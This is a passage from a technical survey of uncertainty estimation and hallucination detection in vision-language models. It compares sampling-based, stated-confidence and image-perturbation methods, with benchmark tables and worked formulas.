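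On OK-VQA, consistency carried some information about BLIP's errors, but less than the model's own probabilities did. With a risk limit of 20%, BLIP could answer 25% of all questions using confidence alone. It could answer 44% of the questions on which all five new answers matched the first, but those were only about 40% of the set, so this amounts to about 18% of all questions. BLIP's error rate was about 52% over all the questions and between 40% and 45% on the fully consistent ones. Picking the same number of questions by BLIP's confidence would have given an error rate of about 30%. Consistency is therefore mainly useful when the model's probabilities are unavailable.

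Checking consistency worked less well on AdVQA. With a risk limit of 30%, BLIP could answer 9% of all questions but only 4% of those with fully consistent answers, so full agreement did not indicate a reliable answer.

*Visual Semantic Entropy* raises the more basic objection that rephrasing measures how sensitive a model is to wording, not whether the image is unclear. Its experiment combined several paraphrases of each question with several slightly noisy copies of the image, and grouped the answers by meaning. For Qwen2.5-VL, the most common paraphrase in a group accounted for 54% of the group's answers on average, and the most common copy of the image for 39%, so the answers depended more on the wording than on the noise. The other three models showed the same pattern, though the gap for Gemma 3 was under three percentage points.

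Part of this result comes from the design, because the noise was faint. In the paper's measurement on another question set, the paraphrases moved the input more than four times as far as the noise did. Khan and Fu also regard sensitivity to wording as evidence in itself, since a model whose answer changes with the phrasing has probably not understood the question.

### Checking captions claim by claim

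Semantic entropy doesn't work directly on long descriptions. Two accurate captions of the same kitchen will mention different details, so neither entails the other. Ten captions could form ten groups and have an entropy of 2.30 whether or not they contain an error. A detector therefore has to split a caption into claims and check each one. *FactSelfCheck* (2025) does this for text-only models by comparing individual facts across several samples. It reports that errors found this way are easier to correct than errors found sentence by sentence.

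Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Logical Closed Loop*, check the objects in a VLM's caption by questioning the same VLM. Their method, LogicCheckGPT, uses GPT-3.5 for the language work and has five steps:

1. GPT-3.5 lists the objects in the caption.
2. The VLM describes each object, up to three times, until GPT-3.5 has extracted at least five attributes. For an apple, one attribute might be "red".
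3. GPT-3.5 turns each attribute into a question that doesn't name the object, such as "Could you tell me all the objects that are red in the image?", and the VLM answers it.
4. GPT-3.5 checks whether each answer includes the original object. If it does, the loop is closed.
5. If the share of closed loops falls below a threshold, the method treats the object as invented, and GPT-3.5 removes it from the caption.

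Wu and colleagues expect few closed loops for an apple the model invented, because its attributes are either made up or borrowed from other objects in the picture. If only one of five questions leads back to the apple, the score is 0.2, below the threshold of 0.4 they used for LLaVA-1.5. The questions ask for "all the objects" because asking for a single object usually returns the most obvious one, and the method would then flag less obvious objects as hallucinated even when they are present.

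SelfCheckGPT, the method used for comparison, samples several replies to the same question and looks for disagreement. The table gives accuracy on 300 adversarial POPE questions.

| Model | No check | SelfCheckGPT | LogicCheckGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl | 50.7% | 66.7% | 82.0% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 72.7% | 73.0% | 82.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 83.3% | 88.7% | 90.0% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 86.7% | 87.7% | 89.0% |

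Without a check, mPLUG-Owl answered yes to almost everything, so any method that changed some of its answers to no could help a lot. The gains on better models were small. For Qwen-VL-Chat, LogicCheckGPT corrected a net seven answers out of 300, and for LLaVA-1.5 it beat SelfCheckGPT by four answers. Wu and colleagues also used POPE questions in their threshold search, which may have favoured their method. On captions of 50 images, GPT-4V's average accuracy rating for LLaVA-1.5 rose from 5.22 to 6.50 after the corrections, and for Qwen-VL-Chat from 8.36 to 8.58.

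The method only covers objects, and a caption with five objects takes roughly 30 extra VLM replies as well as the calls to GPT-3.5. Asking the VLM a yes-or-no question about each claim takes less compute. Han, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch*, found that short yes-or-no answers tend to be reliable. They used conflicts between these answers and the model's own long descriptions to build training data, without human labels or a stronger model. A yes-or-no check can only catch errors that the model contradicts when asked. InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 almost never contradicted their captions in Li and colleagues' POPE tests, so the check would have flagged very little in those two models.

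### Identical answers and repeated errors

Sampling adds little when answers are very short. If the answer is a single letter, there are no paraphrases to group, so semantic entropy only estimates the token entropy, which one pass through the model gives exactly. Suppose a model gives option B a probability of 0.95 and option C the rest. The token entropy is 0.20 nats, but ten samples will all be B about 60% of the time, giving a semantic entropy of 0. If B has a probability of 0.99, this happens about 90% of the time. Many questions then tie at zero, and the method cannot rank them.

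Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, tested twelve VLMs and found that ten sampled answers to a multiple-choice question formed only 1.4 to 2.3 groups by meaning on average, compared with more than five for free-form answers. Semantic entropy also required eleven passes through the model per question, one for the answer and ten for the samples.

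A more serious problem is that a model can give the same wrong answer every time. In an example from *Visual Semantic Entropy*, a VLM looks at a bag and answers "pouch" in every sample, so its semantic entropy is low. The paper examined such errors on VILP, a set of questions whose wording suggests an answer that the image contradicts. Among the questions that Qwen2.5-VL got wrong, semantic entropy was high in the fifth where the model's representation of the image was least definite, but not in the fifth where it was most definite. Over the whole set, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.535 for this model, close to guessing, but 0.660 for Gemma 3. Sampling with slightly altered images made the answers vary more.

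Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect only confabulations, the subset of hallucinations in which the wrong answer is also arbitrary. An error caused by a strong language prior is not arbitrary, because the prior pushes every sample toward the same answer. Seifi and colleagues attribute most of the gap between current methods and a perfect detector to confidently wrong answers.

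One remedy is to compare the answers with those of a different model. *Verify when Uncertain* (2025) finds, for text-only questions, that self-consistency has a performance ceiling and that checking agreement with a second model raises it, even when the second model is weaker. To save computation, its detector uses the second model only when self-consistency is in a middle range. It therefore misses errors that the first model repeats every time, because self-consistency is high for those.

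## Asking the model how sure it is

Sampling takes many extra replies, and many commercial systems don't reveal their word probabilities. Asking the VLM how sure it is takes less computation than sampling and doesn't require those probabilities. Supporters argue that a capable model can judge an answer once it has written it, and that any user can read a stated confidence without extra software. Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025), in *Know What You do not Know*, cite earlier work on text-only models in which stated confidence was sometimes better calibrated than confidence estimated by sampling.

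### Three ways to ask

The most common method is to ask the model for a number. *Overconfidence is Key* (Groot and Valdenegro-Toro, 2024) adds "please rate your confidence in your answer between 0 and 100%" to each question. A model can also show doubt in its wording. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tests text-only models on short stories that either settle a yes-or-no question or leave it open. A well-calibrated model should write "is" when the story settles the question and "might" when it doesn't. Wording is harder to score than a number because "might" has no fixed probability.

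Researchers can also let the model answer "I don't know" and compare the questions it declines with the ones it cannot answer reliably.

P(True) is based on the probability a model gives to the word "true" when asked about its own answer, not on a confidence it writes out. The prompt contains the image, the question and the model's answer, and asks whether the answer is true or false. If a VLM has answered "a sofa" and gives "true" a probability of 0.6 and "false" 0.2, P(True) is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. Paraphrases affect this score less than they affect the probability of the answer itself. The method requires one extra pass through the model and access to its token probabilities.

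The main objection to all three is that the model judges its answer with the same vision and the same language prior that produced it. LLaVA's results were weak when Azachi and colleagues had it judge statements from its own image descriptions, which is consistent with this objection.

### Scoring a stated confidence

Suppose a VLM answers 20 questions and states one of three confidence levels each time.

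| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Accuracy minus confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 7 | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| 80% | 6 | 3 | 0.50 | −0.30 |
| 50% | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | +0.25 |

The ECE ignores the signs of the gaps and is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.24. It doesn't show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident, so Groot and Valdenegro-Toro introduced the net calibration error (NCE), which keeps the signs. Here the NCE is −0.10 − 0.09 + 0.05 = −0.14, which means the model is overconfident on balance. Gaps in opposite directions cancel in the NCE, so it is only useful alongside the ECE. The AUROC in this example is 0.52, close to guessing, partly because many right and wrong answers have the same stated confidence.

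Ties like these are common. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) found that text-only models mostly state confidences between 80% and 100%, in multiples of five, and suggested that the models imitate how people talk about confidence.

### Overconfidence in commercial VLMs

Groot and Valdenegro-Toro tested GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision in December 2023 on 39 private photographs taken in Japan, with questions they chose to be hard. GPT-4V was right 51.2% of the time and stated a mean confidence of 62.6%, for an ECE of 11.3 points. Gemini was right 50.0% of the time with a mean confidence of 88.4%, for an ECE of 38.4 points. Each model's NCE was negative and equal in size to its ECE, so neither model was underconfident in any confidence bin. When asked to count the octopuses in a photograph of five, GPT-4V answered one and Gemini answered two, both with 100% confidence.

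GPT-4V scored better partly because it sometimes declined to answer. When asked to count a flock of birds in flight, it replied that an exact count was not feasible and gave a confidence of 0%, which counts as perfect calibration.

Borszukovszki and colleagues tested whether GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus state lower confidence when images are degraded by random noise, blur or JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. They used 36 easy questions, 29 hard ones and 13 counting tasks, and checked more than 3,700 answers by hand. As the damage increased, accuracy fell but stated confidence fell much less, so calibration error rose. This rise was clear for every model and type of damage on the hard questions, but on the easy ones it was clear only for Claude and Gemini with noisy images.

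GPT-4V again had the lowest calibration error, but on the hard questions it refused far more often than the other two models. Borszukovszki and colleagues left refusals out of both accuracy and ECE, so a model that declined the worst images was scored on easier ones. They argue this is partly fair because a refusal is better than a wrong guess.

In the counting tasks, the models had to give a range with a 95% chance of containing the correct count. The ranges contained the true number less than 25% of the time in most conditions. The models' single best guesses were often fairly close, but the ranges around them were too narrow.

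### Reasoning models

Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (*Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, 2025) ran a much larger comparison. They asked each model to reason step by step, then give an answer and its confidence. They sorted the models into ordinary instruction-following models, models that reason in text before answering (such as OpenAI's o1), and models that can also work with the image while reasoning (OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini). The table shows some results on MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions with images, and MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems.

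| Model | MMMU-Pro accuracy | MMMU-Pro ECE | MathVista accuracy | MathVista ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73.7% | 0.047 | 50.0% | 0.242 |
| o4-mini | 68.7% | 0.174 | 48.5% | 0.388 |
| o1 | 70.4% | 0.245 | 46.7% | 0.474 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.0% | 0.321 | 47.9% | 0.485 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 53.8% | 0.392 | 49.9% | 0.466 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 38.7% | 0.496 | 45.5% | 0.418 |

A model that always states 90% confidence gets a lower ECE just by being right more often, so the MMMU-Pro figures partly reflect accuracy. MathVista is a fairer test because the models' accuracies are close, and there o3 had about half the calibration error of Qwen2.5-VL 72B. Text reasoning helped less, since o1 was barely better calibrated than GPT-4.1. The reasoning version of Kimi-VL had a lower ECE than the ordinary version on MMMU-Pro (0.433 versus 0.492) but a higher one on a set of factual questions (0.476 versus 0.421).

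Xuan and colleagues also gave the models the same content as an image or as text, for example a mathematical function as a graph or as a formula. On the mathematics problems, GPT-4.1's ECE was 0.111 with images and 0.007 with text, and Qwen2.5-VL 72B's was 0.353 with images and 0.008 with text. The models usually solved the text versions, which justified their high confidence, but they stayed confident when the image made the problem harder. Across all tasks in this test, however, o3 was slightly better calibrated on images (0.037) than on text (0.081).

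This is the best evidence that stated confidence can work on images, but it comes from two closed OpenAI models, so outside researchers cannot tell which part of the training was responsible. OpenAI has since replaced both models, and the results may not carry over to current ones.

### Calibration before and after visual training

*Unveiling Uncertainty* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a language model on images damages its calibration. Using multiple-choice questions, it compared LLaVA-1.5 after the first training stage, which changes only the connector, with the finished model. It took the probability of the chosen option as the confidence instead of asking the model for a number. On MMBench, a general test of image understanding, the 13-billion-parameter version went from underconfident (63.6% accuracy, 42.3% confidence) to overconfident (74.1% and 83.6%), but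 its ECE fell from 0.235 to 0.101. On SEED-Bench, its ECE rose from 0.101 to 0.139.

Visual training didn't consistently change calibration on text-only questions either. LLaVA-13B was worse calibrated than Vicuna-13B, the language model it is built on (ECE of 0.308 against 0.253), but Qwen-VL-Chat was better calibrated than Qwen-7B (0.099 against 0.134). Visual training therefore doesn't seem to be the main cause of poor calibration, because the language models were already poorly calibrated.

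Chen and colleagues also replaced images with accurate descriptions written by GPT-4V. LLaVA was much more confident with the description than with the image after the first training stage, but the gap was small after the second.

### Whether "I don't know" is informative

To test the "I don't know" option, Chen and colleagues asked LLaVA each question ten times and counted a question as known only if all ten answers were right. Without a special instruction, LLaVA never declined to answer. They then told it to say so if it didn't know. The table shows how often the 7-billion-parameter version declined.

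| Question set | Declined, unknown questions | Declined, known questions |
|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 627 of 2,292 (27%) | 150 of 2,085 (7%) |
| PathVQA (pathology images) | 1,532 of 2,610 (59%) | 95 of 198 (48%) |

On MMBench, the model's refusals gave some indication of which questions it couldn't answer. On the pathology images in PathVQA, it declined nearly half of the questions it could answer reliably, so the instruction mostly made it more cautious overall. The paper's summary score counts both answering known questions and declining unknown ones as correct. It rose from 7% to 58% on PathVQA because the model could reliably answer so few questions that declining many of them barely lowered the score.

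They also wrote questions about news photographs from July 2024, after the tested models had been released. On a sample of 1,000 questions, GPT-4o declined to answer 6.1% without the instruction and 69.7% with it, while Claude 3 Haiku declined 13.3% without it and 67.7% with it. They assumed that none of these questions was answerable, so a model that declined every question would have scored perfectly.

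### Stated confidence against word probability

A model's probabilities may carry a useful signal even when the confidence it states is useless. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, tested this on two small open models, using four-option questions about 100 food photographs that he damaged in six ways. Qwen2-VL-2B's mean stated confidence was between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition. SmolVLM gave a readable number in only one of five trial runs, even with the best of three prompts.

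Ferdous compared Qwen2-VL-2B's stated confidence with the average probability of the answer's tokens. On heavily blurred photographs, the token probability had an AUROC of 0.96 and the stated confidence 0.57. Under strong glare, the figures were 0.91 and 0.69. These gaps are large, but they are based on about 7 wrong answers for blur and about 13 for glare. The figures for undamaged photographs (0.92 and 0.49) are based on a single wrong answer.

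The only condition with many errors was severe darkness, where accuracy fell from 99% to 22%. The token probability reached 0.62 and the stated confidence 0.68, a difference well within the margin of error. The mean token probability fell by only 0.057 and the mean stated confidence by 0.029. Ferdous recommends checking the image quality before the model sees the photograph. This is sensible because neither measure gave a usable warning, but it only covers damage that a separate check can recognize.

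### Repairing the confidence

The simplest repair is temperature scaling, which adjusts the model's logits, the raw scores that it converts into probabilities. If lⱼ is the logit of option j, the new probability is:

pⱼ = exp(lⱼ / T) ÷ Σ exp(lₖ / T), summed over all options k

Developers choose the single value of T that best fits a set of labelled examples. With two options and a probability of 0.90 for the first, T = 2 lowers that probability to 0.75 and T = 0.5 raises it to 0.99. Chen and colleagues found that choosing T this way reduced the ECE of VLMs on MMBench, with the largest reductions for the worst-calibrated models.

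Temperature scaling uses the same T for every image, so it can fail when conditions change. Ferdous fitted a T of 0.5 on undamaged photographs, where the model was slightly underconfident, and this cut the ECE on those photographs from 0.090 to 0.002. In severe darkness, the same T pushed the confidence up further and raised the ECE from 0.650 to 0.756. With two options, scaling also leaves the ranking of answers by confidence unchanged, so it cannot improve AUROC.

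Changing the prompt can also improve calibration. Xuan and colleagues asked the model to describe the image and rate its confidence in the description before answering the question. For Qwen2.5-VL 72B, this lowered the ECE from 0.431 to 0.365 and raised accuracy from 53.7% to 57.0%. The gain in accuracy could explain about half of the drop in ECE. Asking the model for its confidence in a separate turn after the answer gave an ECE of 0.402.

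Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Object-Level Verbalized Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language Models via Semantic Perturbation*, trained models to connect confidence with how visible an object is. Their method has four steps:

1. A small language model picks out the object that the question and answer are about, such as a steak on a plate.
2. An object detector and a segmentation model find the pixels that belong to it.
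3. The software picks a target confidence c between 0% and 100% and adds noise to those pixels only. The number of noise steps is a fixed maximum multiplied by (1 − c/100), so a target of 80% gets a fifth of the maximum.
4. The VLM learns to state c when asked how certain it is about "the model's answer". A further round of training teaches it to prefer c to 100% − c, for example 80% to 20%.

The question in step 4 refers to the model in the third person because asking about "your answer" often produced inflated ratings. On the adversarial POPE questions, ECE fell from 0.185 to 0.129 for InternVL2, from 0.379 to 0.240 for Phi-3.5, and from 0.477 to 0.395 for Qwen2-VL. On the random questions, Qwen2-VL's ECE fell only from 0.412 to 0.405. Adding noise to the whole image instead of the object brought no improvement.

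The trained models were still poorly calibrated in some cases. Zhao and colleagues report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Training improved Qwen-VL's score on attribute questions from 0.473 to 0.278, but a model that always stated 50% would get a better score of 0.25. The training labels are also only guesses at the right confidence, because a steak in a photo with half the maximum noise may still be easy to recognize or already be unrecognizable.

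For medical questions, Kriz, Janes and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt4Trust*, left the VLM unchanged and trained a small language model to write extra instructions for it. They used reinforcement learning, rewarding the small model when its instructions led to good results. They prioritized accuracy in high-confidence answers, because a clinician may act on those without checking. Mila, the Quebec institute where they work, reports that the method also improved accuracy on medical image questions. *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* uses reinforcement learning to train the VLM itself to write a confidence alongside each report.

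*Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) instead questions a medical VLM several times and has a separate language model assess the replies. The paper reports better agreement between confidence and accuracy. A reviewer for MICCAI, a medical-imaging conference, objected that the paper doesn't justify treating the second model as an expert. If that model is no more accurate than the VLM, its assessment could add errors.

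## Changing or removing the image to see whether the answer depends on it

The language prior affects word probabilities, repeated sampling and stated confidence, so a VLM whose prior favors yellow bananas may call a green one yellow with high confidence. Another group of detectors tries to separate the prior's effect from uncertainty about the image by changing or removing the image and comparing the results.

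Park, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *VAUQ*, give evidence that this is needed. They split the VILP questions by whether the image fits common knowledge or contradicts it. Token entropy was no better than guessing on the contradicting images. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, its AUROC was 0.832 on the images that fit and 0.484 on the images that didn't. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the figures were 0.684 and 0.445. Stated confidence and semantic entropy also did much worse on the contradicting images.

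Stability tests make edits to the image that shouldn't matter, such as a faint blur, and treat a changed answer as a warning. Dependence tests damage or hide the image and treat an unchanged answer as a warning. Whether an unchanged answer is reassuring or worrying therefore depends on how much the edit damages the image.

### Harmless edits: VL-Uncertainty and Uncertainty-o

*VL-Uncertainty* (Zhang, Zhang and Zheng, 2024) adds a stability test to semantic entropy. The method makes five copies of the image with increasing blur, and a small language model rewrites the question five times at increasing temperature. The method pairs them in order, from the lightest blur and mildest rewording to the heaviest blur and strongest rewording. The VLM answers all five pairs, and the semantic entropy of its answers is the uncertainty score.

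The method flags an answer if the score is above 1. With natural logarithms and five samples, this happens when no meaning is shared by at least three samples. Groups of three, one and one samples with the same meaning give a score of 0.95, while groups of two, two and one give 1.05.

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on ten VLMs and four sets of questions, and it beat ordinary semantic entropy in all 40 combinations. On MM-Vet, a set of 218 free-form questions, the share of answers that the method classified correctly rose by 0.9 to 11.0 points. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, it rose by 2.2 points or less for nine of the ten models. The share classified correctly depends on how often the model is wrong, because a detector that flags nothing scores 90% on a model that gets 90% of its answers right.

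A follow-up paper, *Uncertainty-o* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), applied the same idea to video, audio and 3D point clouds as well as images. With InternVL on three image sets, AUROC rose from 0.658 to 0.680, from 0.606 to 0.635 and from 0.601 to 0.655. With GPT-4o on MM-Vet, it rose from 0.528 to 0.561. The gains are consistent, but an AUROC of 0.561 is still close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

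### Reversing the question: FESTA

Stability tests cannot catch a model that gives the same wrong answer however the image is blurred. Bhattacharya, Kulkarni and Ganapathy (2025), in *FESTA*, added a test in which the answer ought to change. Suppose a VLM answers "yes" to "Is the cat to the left of the car?" The software first makes harmless edits (greyscale, noise or mild blur for the image, and paraphrases for the question), after which the answer should still be "yes". It then reverses the question to "Is the cat to the right of the car?", which should turn the answer to "no". If q is the share of replies that repeat the original answer, the score is:

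FESTA = −log q(harmless edits) − log [1 − q(reversed questions)]

If 9 of 10 replies are still "yes" after harmless edits, the first term is 0.11. If 8 of 10 replies to the reversed questions are also "yes", the second term is 1.61, and the total is 1.71. For a model that says "yes" to everything, the first term is zero and the second is infinite.

Bhattacharya and colleagues tested five VLMs on two-choice questions about the positions of objects, 143 from the BLINK set and 100 from the VSR set. The average AUROC was 0.86 on BLINK and 0.88 on VSR, compared with 0.69 and 0.62 for the best competing method on each set. These are the largest gains of any method in this group, but some of them are measured on very few errors. Qwen2.5-VL answered 95% of the VSR questions correctly, so its AUROC of 0.92 depends on about five wrong answers.

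The main results also reverse only the question, because it is hard to reverse an image automatically. They therefore show whether the model follows the wording, which it can do from a language prior without using the image. A model that assumes cats sit under cars will say "yes" to "under" and "no" to "above", and will get a low score even if the cat in the image is on the roof. For "left of" and "right of" questions, Bhattacharya and colleagues also mirrored the image, which does test whether the model uses it, and again saw improvements.

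### A worked example with and without the image

Dependence tests compare a model's predictions with and without the image. In the made-up example below, three VLMs answer "What colour is the banana?" about a photograph of a green banana. The probabilities are listed in the order green, yellow, brown.

| Model | Answer | With image | Without image | Entropy with image | Entropy without image | Divergence |
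|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | green | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.30, 0.50, 0.20 | 0.61 | 1.03 | 0.13 |
| B | yellow | 0.15, 0.80, 0.05 | 0.15, 0.80, 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0 |
| C | green | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.15, 0.80, 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.24 |

The entropy with the image is the same for all three models, so it cannot show that B is wrong. The last column is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions p and q are:

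JSD(p, q) = ½ Σ p log(p / m) + ½ Σ q log(q / m), where m = (p + q) / 2

It is zero for identical distributions and at most 0.69. Model B's prediction is the same without the image, which suggests that "yellow" came from the language prior.

However, if the photograph had shown a yellow banana, B could have produced the same numbers and been right. A dependence test cannot distinguish a model that did not use the image from one whose correct answer matches what it would have answered without the image.

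### VAUQ: hiding the regions the model attends to

Park and colleagues measure how much the image reduces the model's entropy. They found that removing the whole image also removes irrelevant background, so their method, VAUQ, hides only the patches that matter most. It adds up the attention from the answer's tokens to each image patch over the middle and later layers, and blocks the patches with the highest totals (the top 60% in one of the examples). The model then processes its own answer a second time. If H is the token entropy averaged over the answer, the score is:

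IS = H(answer | image with top patches hidden, question) − H(answer | image, question)

VAUQ = H(answer | image, question) − α × IS

IS stands for image-information score, and α sets its weight. A large IS means that the model became much less certain without those patches, and it lowers the uncertainty score. For simplicity, suppose that the hidden patches cover the whole banana photograph and that α is 1. Model A then scores 0.61 − 0.42, or about 0.20, and model B scores 0.61.

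Model C also scores 0.61, although it used the image and got the answer right. Its entropy is the same with and without the image because it moved from one confident answer to another. VAUQ compares how spread out the two distributions are, not which answers are most likely, so it can miss cases where the image changes an answer the model would otherwise give confidently.

Park and colleagues tested four VLMs on four sets of questions and had GPT-5 grade the answers. The table gives the AUROC on VILP and on VisualCoT, a set of questions with human-marked evidence regions.

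| Model | VILP: semantic entropy | VILP: VL-Uncertainty | VILP: VAUQ | VisualCoT: semantic entropy | VisualCoT: VL-Uncertainty | VisualCoT: VAUQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.637 | 0.556 | 0.770 | 0.751 | 0.652 | 0.778 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.635 | 0.586 | 0.695 | 0.757 | 0.777 | 0.802 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.520 | 0.579 | 0.641 | 0.533 | 0.623 | 0.680 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.642 | 0.674 | 0.652 | 0.663 | 0.658 | 0.772 |

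VAUQ did best in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, and VL-Uncertainty did best in the other two. VL-Uncertainty beat semantic entropy in only 10 of the 16, a weaker result than in its developers' own tests. Park and colleagues tuned α and the share of patches hidden, which may have favoured their method. When they chose these values on MM-Vet and applied them to CVBench, the AUROC for LLaVA-1.5-7B was 0.723 instead of 0.732, so the advantage doesn't seem to depend on careful tuning.

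The two parts of the score do well on different kinds of VILP image. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the image-information score alone had an AUROC of 0.752 on images that contradict common knowledge, and entropy had 0.484. On images that fit common knowledge, the image-information score had 0.609 and entropy had 0.832. The combined score had 0.704 on the first kind and 0.836 on the second. Many correct answers about the second kind are like the yellow banana, because the model would have given them even without the image. Only the entropy term keeps the method from flagging these answers.

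### VIG-TUQ: using the image to decide which words count

Hoche, Brellmann and Franchi (2026), in *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation*, also compare predictions with and without the image, but they don't treat a small difference as a sign of error. Their method, VIG-TUQ, uses the difference to decide how much each word's entropy should count. If dₜ is the Jensen-Shannon divergence at token t, and Aₜ is that token's share of the answer's total attention to the image in one chosen layer, the score is:

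Sₜ = dₜ ÷ Σ dᵢ, summed over all tokens in the answer

VIG-TUQ = Σ (α₁ Sₜ + α₂ Aₜ) × Hₜ

Suppose a model answers "green banana", with a divergence of 0.24 for "green" and 0.06 for "banana". The weights Sₜ are then 0.8 and 0.2. If the entropies are 0.61 and 0.10, and we use only the divergence part with α₁ = 1, the score is 0.51, compared with 0.36 for a plain average. The score is higher because "green", the more uncertain word, also depends more on the image and so gets more weight.

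VIG-TUQ solves a different problem from VAUQ. If the model mentions a fork that isn't in the image because of the word "broccoli", the divergence is near zero and the fork's entropy hardly counts, so VIG-TUQ gives the least weight to the errors that dependence tests target. The divergence also has no effect on one-token answers, where Sₜ is always 1. All three models in the banana example would get the same VIG-TUQ score, because the attention share of a single token must also be 1.

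Hoche and colleagues tested seven VLMs on OK-VQA, AdVQA, VizWiz (questions that blind people asked about their own photographs) and VQA-RAD (questions about radiology images). The table gives the AUROC averaged over the models.

| Method | OK-VQA | VizWiz | VQA-RAD | AdVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.627 | 0.650 | 0.642 | 0.612 |
| VIG-TUQ, divergence only | 0.628 | 0.664 | 0.638 | 0.605 |
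| VIG-TUQ, attention only | 0.648 | 0.676 | 0.670 | 0.629 |
| VIG-TUQ, both | 0.653 | 0.679 | 0.684 | 0.631 |
| Kernel language entropy | 0.690 | 0.682 | 0.656 | 0.646 |

Most of the gain comes from attention. Used alone, the comparison with and without the image made almost no difference overall and lowered the AUROC on two of the four sets. The full method did worse than kernel language entropy, which needs several sampled answers, on every set except VQA-RAD. Hoche and colleagues tuned the weights for each model and question set. With one setting per model, the method still beat token entropy for all seven models, but by less.

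### VASE: contrasting a clean image with a noisy one

Liao, Hu and colleagues designed VASE (vision-amplified semantic entropy) for medical questions, where even a moderate edit can destroy the detail that decides a diagnosis. Liao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Amplified Semantic Entropy for Hallucination Detection in Medical Visual Question Answering*, sample ten answers to lightly cropped, rotated, shifted or brightened copies of the image. They then sample answers to a copy with added noise, group all the answers by meaning, and compute:

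P*(c) = softmax[(1 + α) × P(c | image, question) − α × P(c | noisy image, question)]

VASE = −Σ P*(c) log P*(c), summed over the groups c

Softmax turns the numbers in the bracket into probabilities, using the formula for temperature scaling at T = 1. Liao and colleagues set α to 1. Suppose nine of the ten answers about a chest X-ray place a finding in the right lower lobe and one places it in the right middle lobe. If the noisy image gives the same 0.9 and 0.1, the bracket contains 0.9 and 0.1, softmax turns them into 0.69 and 0.31, and VASE is 0.62. If the noisy image gives 0.5 and 0.5, the bracket contains 1.3 and −0.3, and VASE falls to 0.45. An answer that noise doesn't change gets a higher uncertainty score, as in a dependence test.

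The formula behaves differently when all the answers agree. If every answer to the clean and noisy images is "right lower lobe", the answers form one group and VASE is zero. If half the answers to the noisy image change, they form two groups and VASE rises to 0.37, so in this case a change counts as a warning. A model that repeats the same error every time, with or without noise, gets the lowest possible score.

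Liao and colleagues tested their method on CheXagent, a VLM for chest X-rays, and LLaVA-Med, a medical version of LLaVA. On 12,143 open-ended questions about chest X-rays, it raised the AUROC from 0.865 with semantic entropy to 0.878 for CheXagent, and from 0.748 to 0.759 for LLaVA-Med. On the 200 open-ended questions in VQA-RAD, the AUROC rose from 0.730 to 0.765 for CheXagent and from 0.636 to 0.667 for LLaVA-Med. The larger gains are on the smaller set, so chance may explain part of them. A later version of the method, UniVRSE, also covers whole radiology reports.

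### HEDGE: the same scores under different settings

*HEDGE* compares VASE with semantic entropy and with RadFlag, which measures the share of sampled answers that disagree with the first answer. It uses VQA-RAD and 500 questions about endoscopy images from KvasirVQA-x1. The table gives the AUROC for the default prompt, with ten clean and ten altered samples per question. Answers are grouped by entailment, with the question attached to each answer.

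| Model | VQA-RAD: semantic entropy | VQA-RAD: VASE | Endoscopy: semantic entropy | Endoscopy: VASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med | 0.753 | 0.725 | 0.778 | 0.779 |
| Med-Gemma | 0.690 | 0.714 | 0.610 | 0.627 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.755 | 0.756 | 0.875 | 0.879 |

*HEDGE* treats differences of 0.01 to 0.02 as possible noise and concludes that VASE is usually the strongest of the three scores. In this table, VASE is clearly ahead only for Med-Gemma on VQA-RAD. For LLaVA-Med on VQA-RAD, VASE did worse than semantic entropy under all four prompts when the software grouped answers by entailment. Liao and colleagues found the reverse with the same model and questions. The two studies used different prompts and different models to grade the answers, so VASE's advantage over semantic entropy probably depends on such choices.

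The method of grouping answers mattered about as much as the choice of score. For Qwen2.5-VL on VQA-RAD with the default prompt, VASE had an AUROC of 0.756 with entailment and 0.707 with vector similarity. For short labels on the endoscopy images, without the question attached, vector similarity did better, with 0.800 against 0.783 for entailment. The similarity threshold was tuned but the entailment model was not, which favours vector similarity. Prompts that asked for one full sentence generally made errors harder to detect than prompts that asked for a short phrase.

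*HEDGE* also varied the number of samples from 1 to 30 for Qwen2.5-VL on VQA-RAD. Gains were small beyond 10 to 15 clean samples and the same number of altered ones. With one of each, VASE had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.75, depending on the prompt and the grouping, while semantic entropy had 0.50. The comparison is uneven because VASE gets two answers, while the entropy of a single answer is always zero. By Liao and colleagues' formula, VASE with two answers is zero if they agree and 0.19 if they differ, so its success here is better evidence for stability tests than for dependence tests.

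### How strong an edit can be
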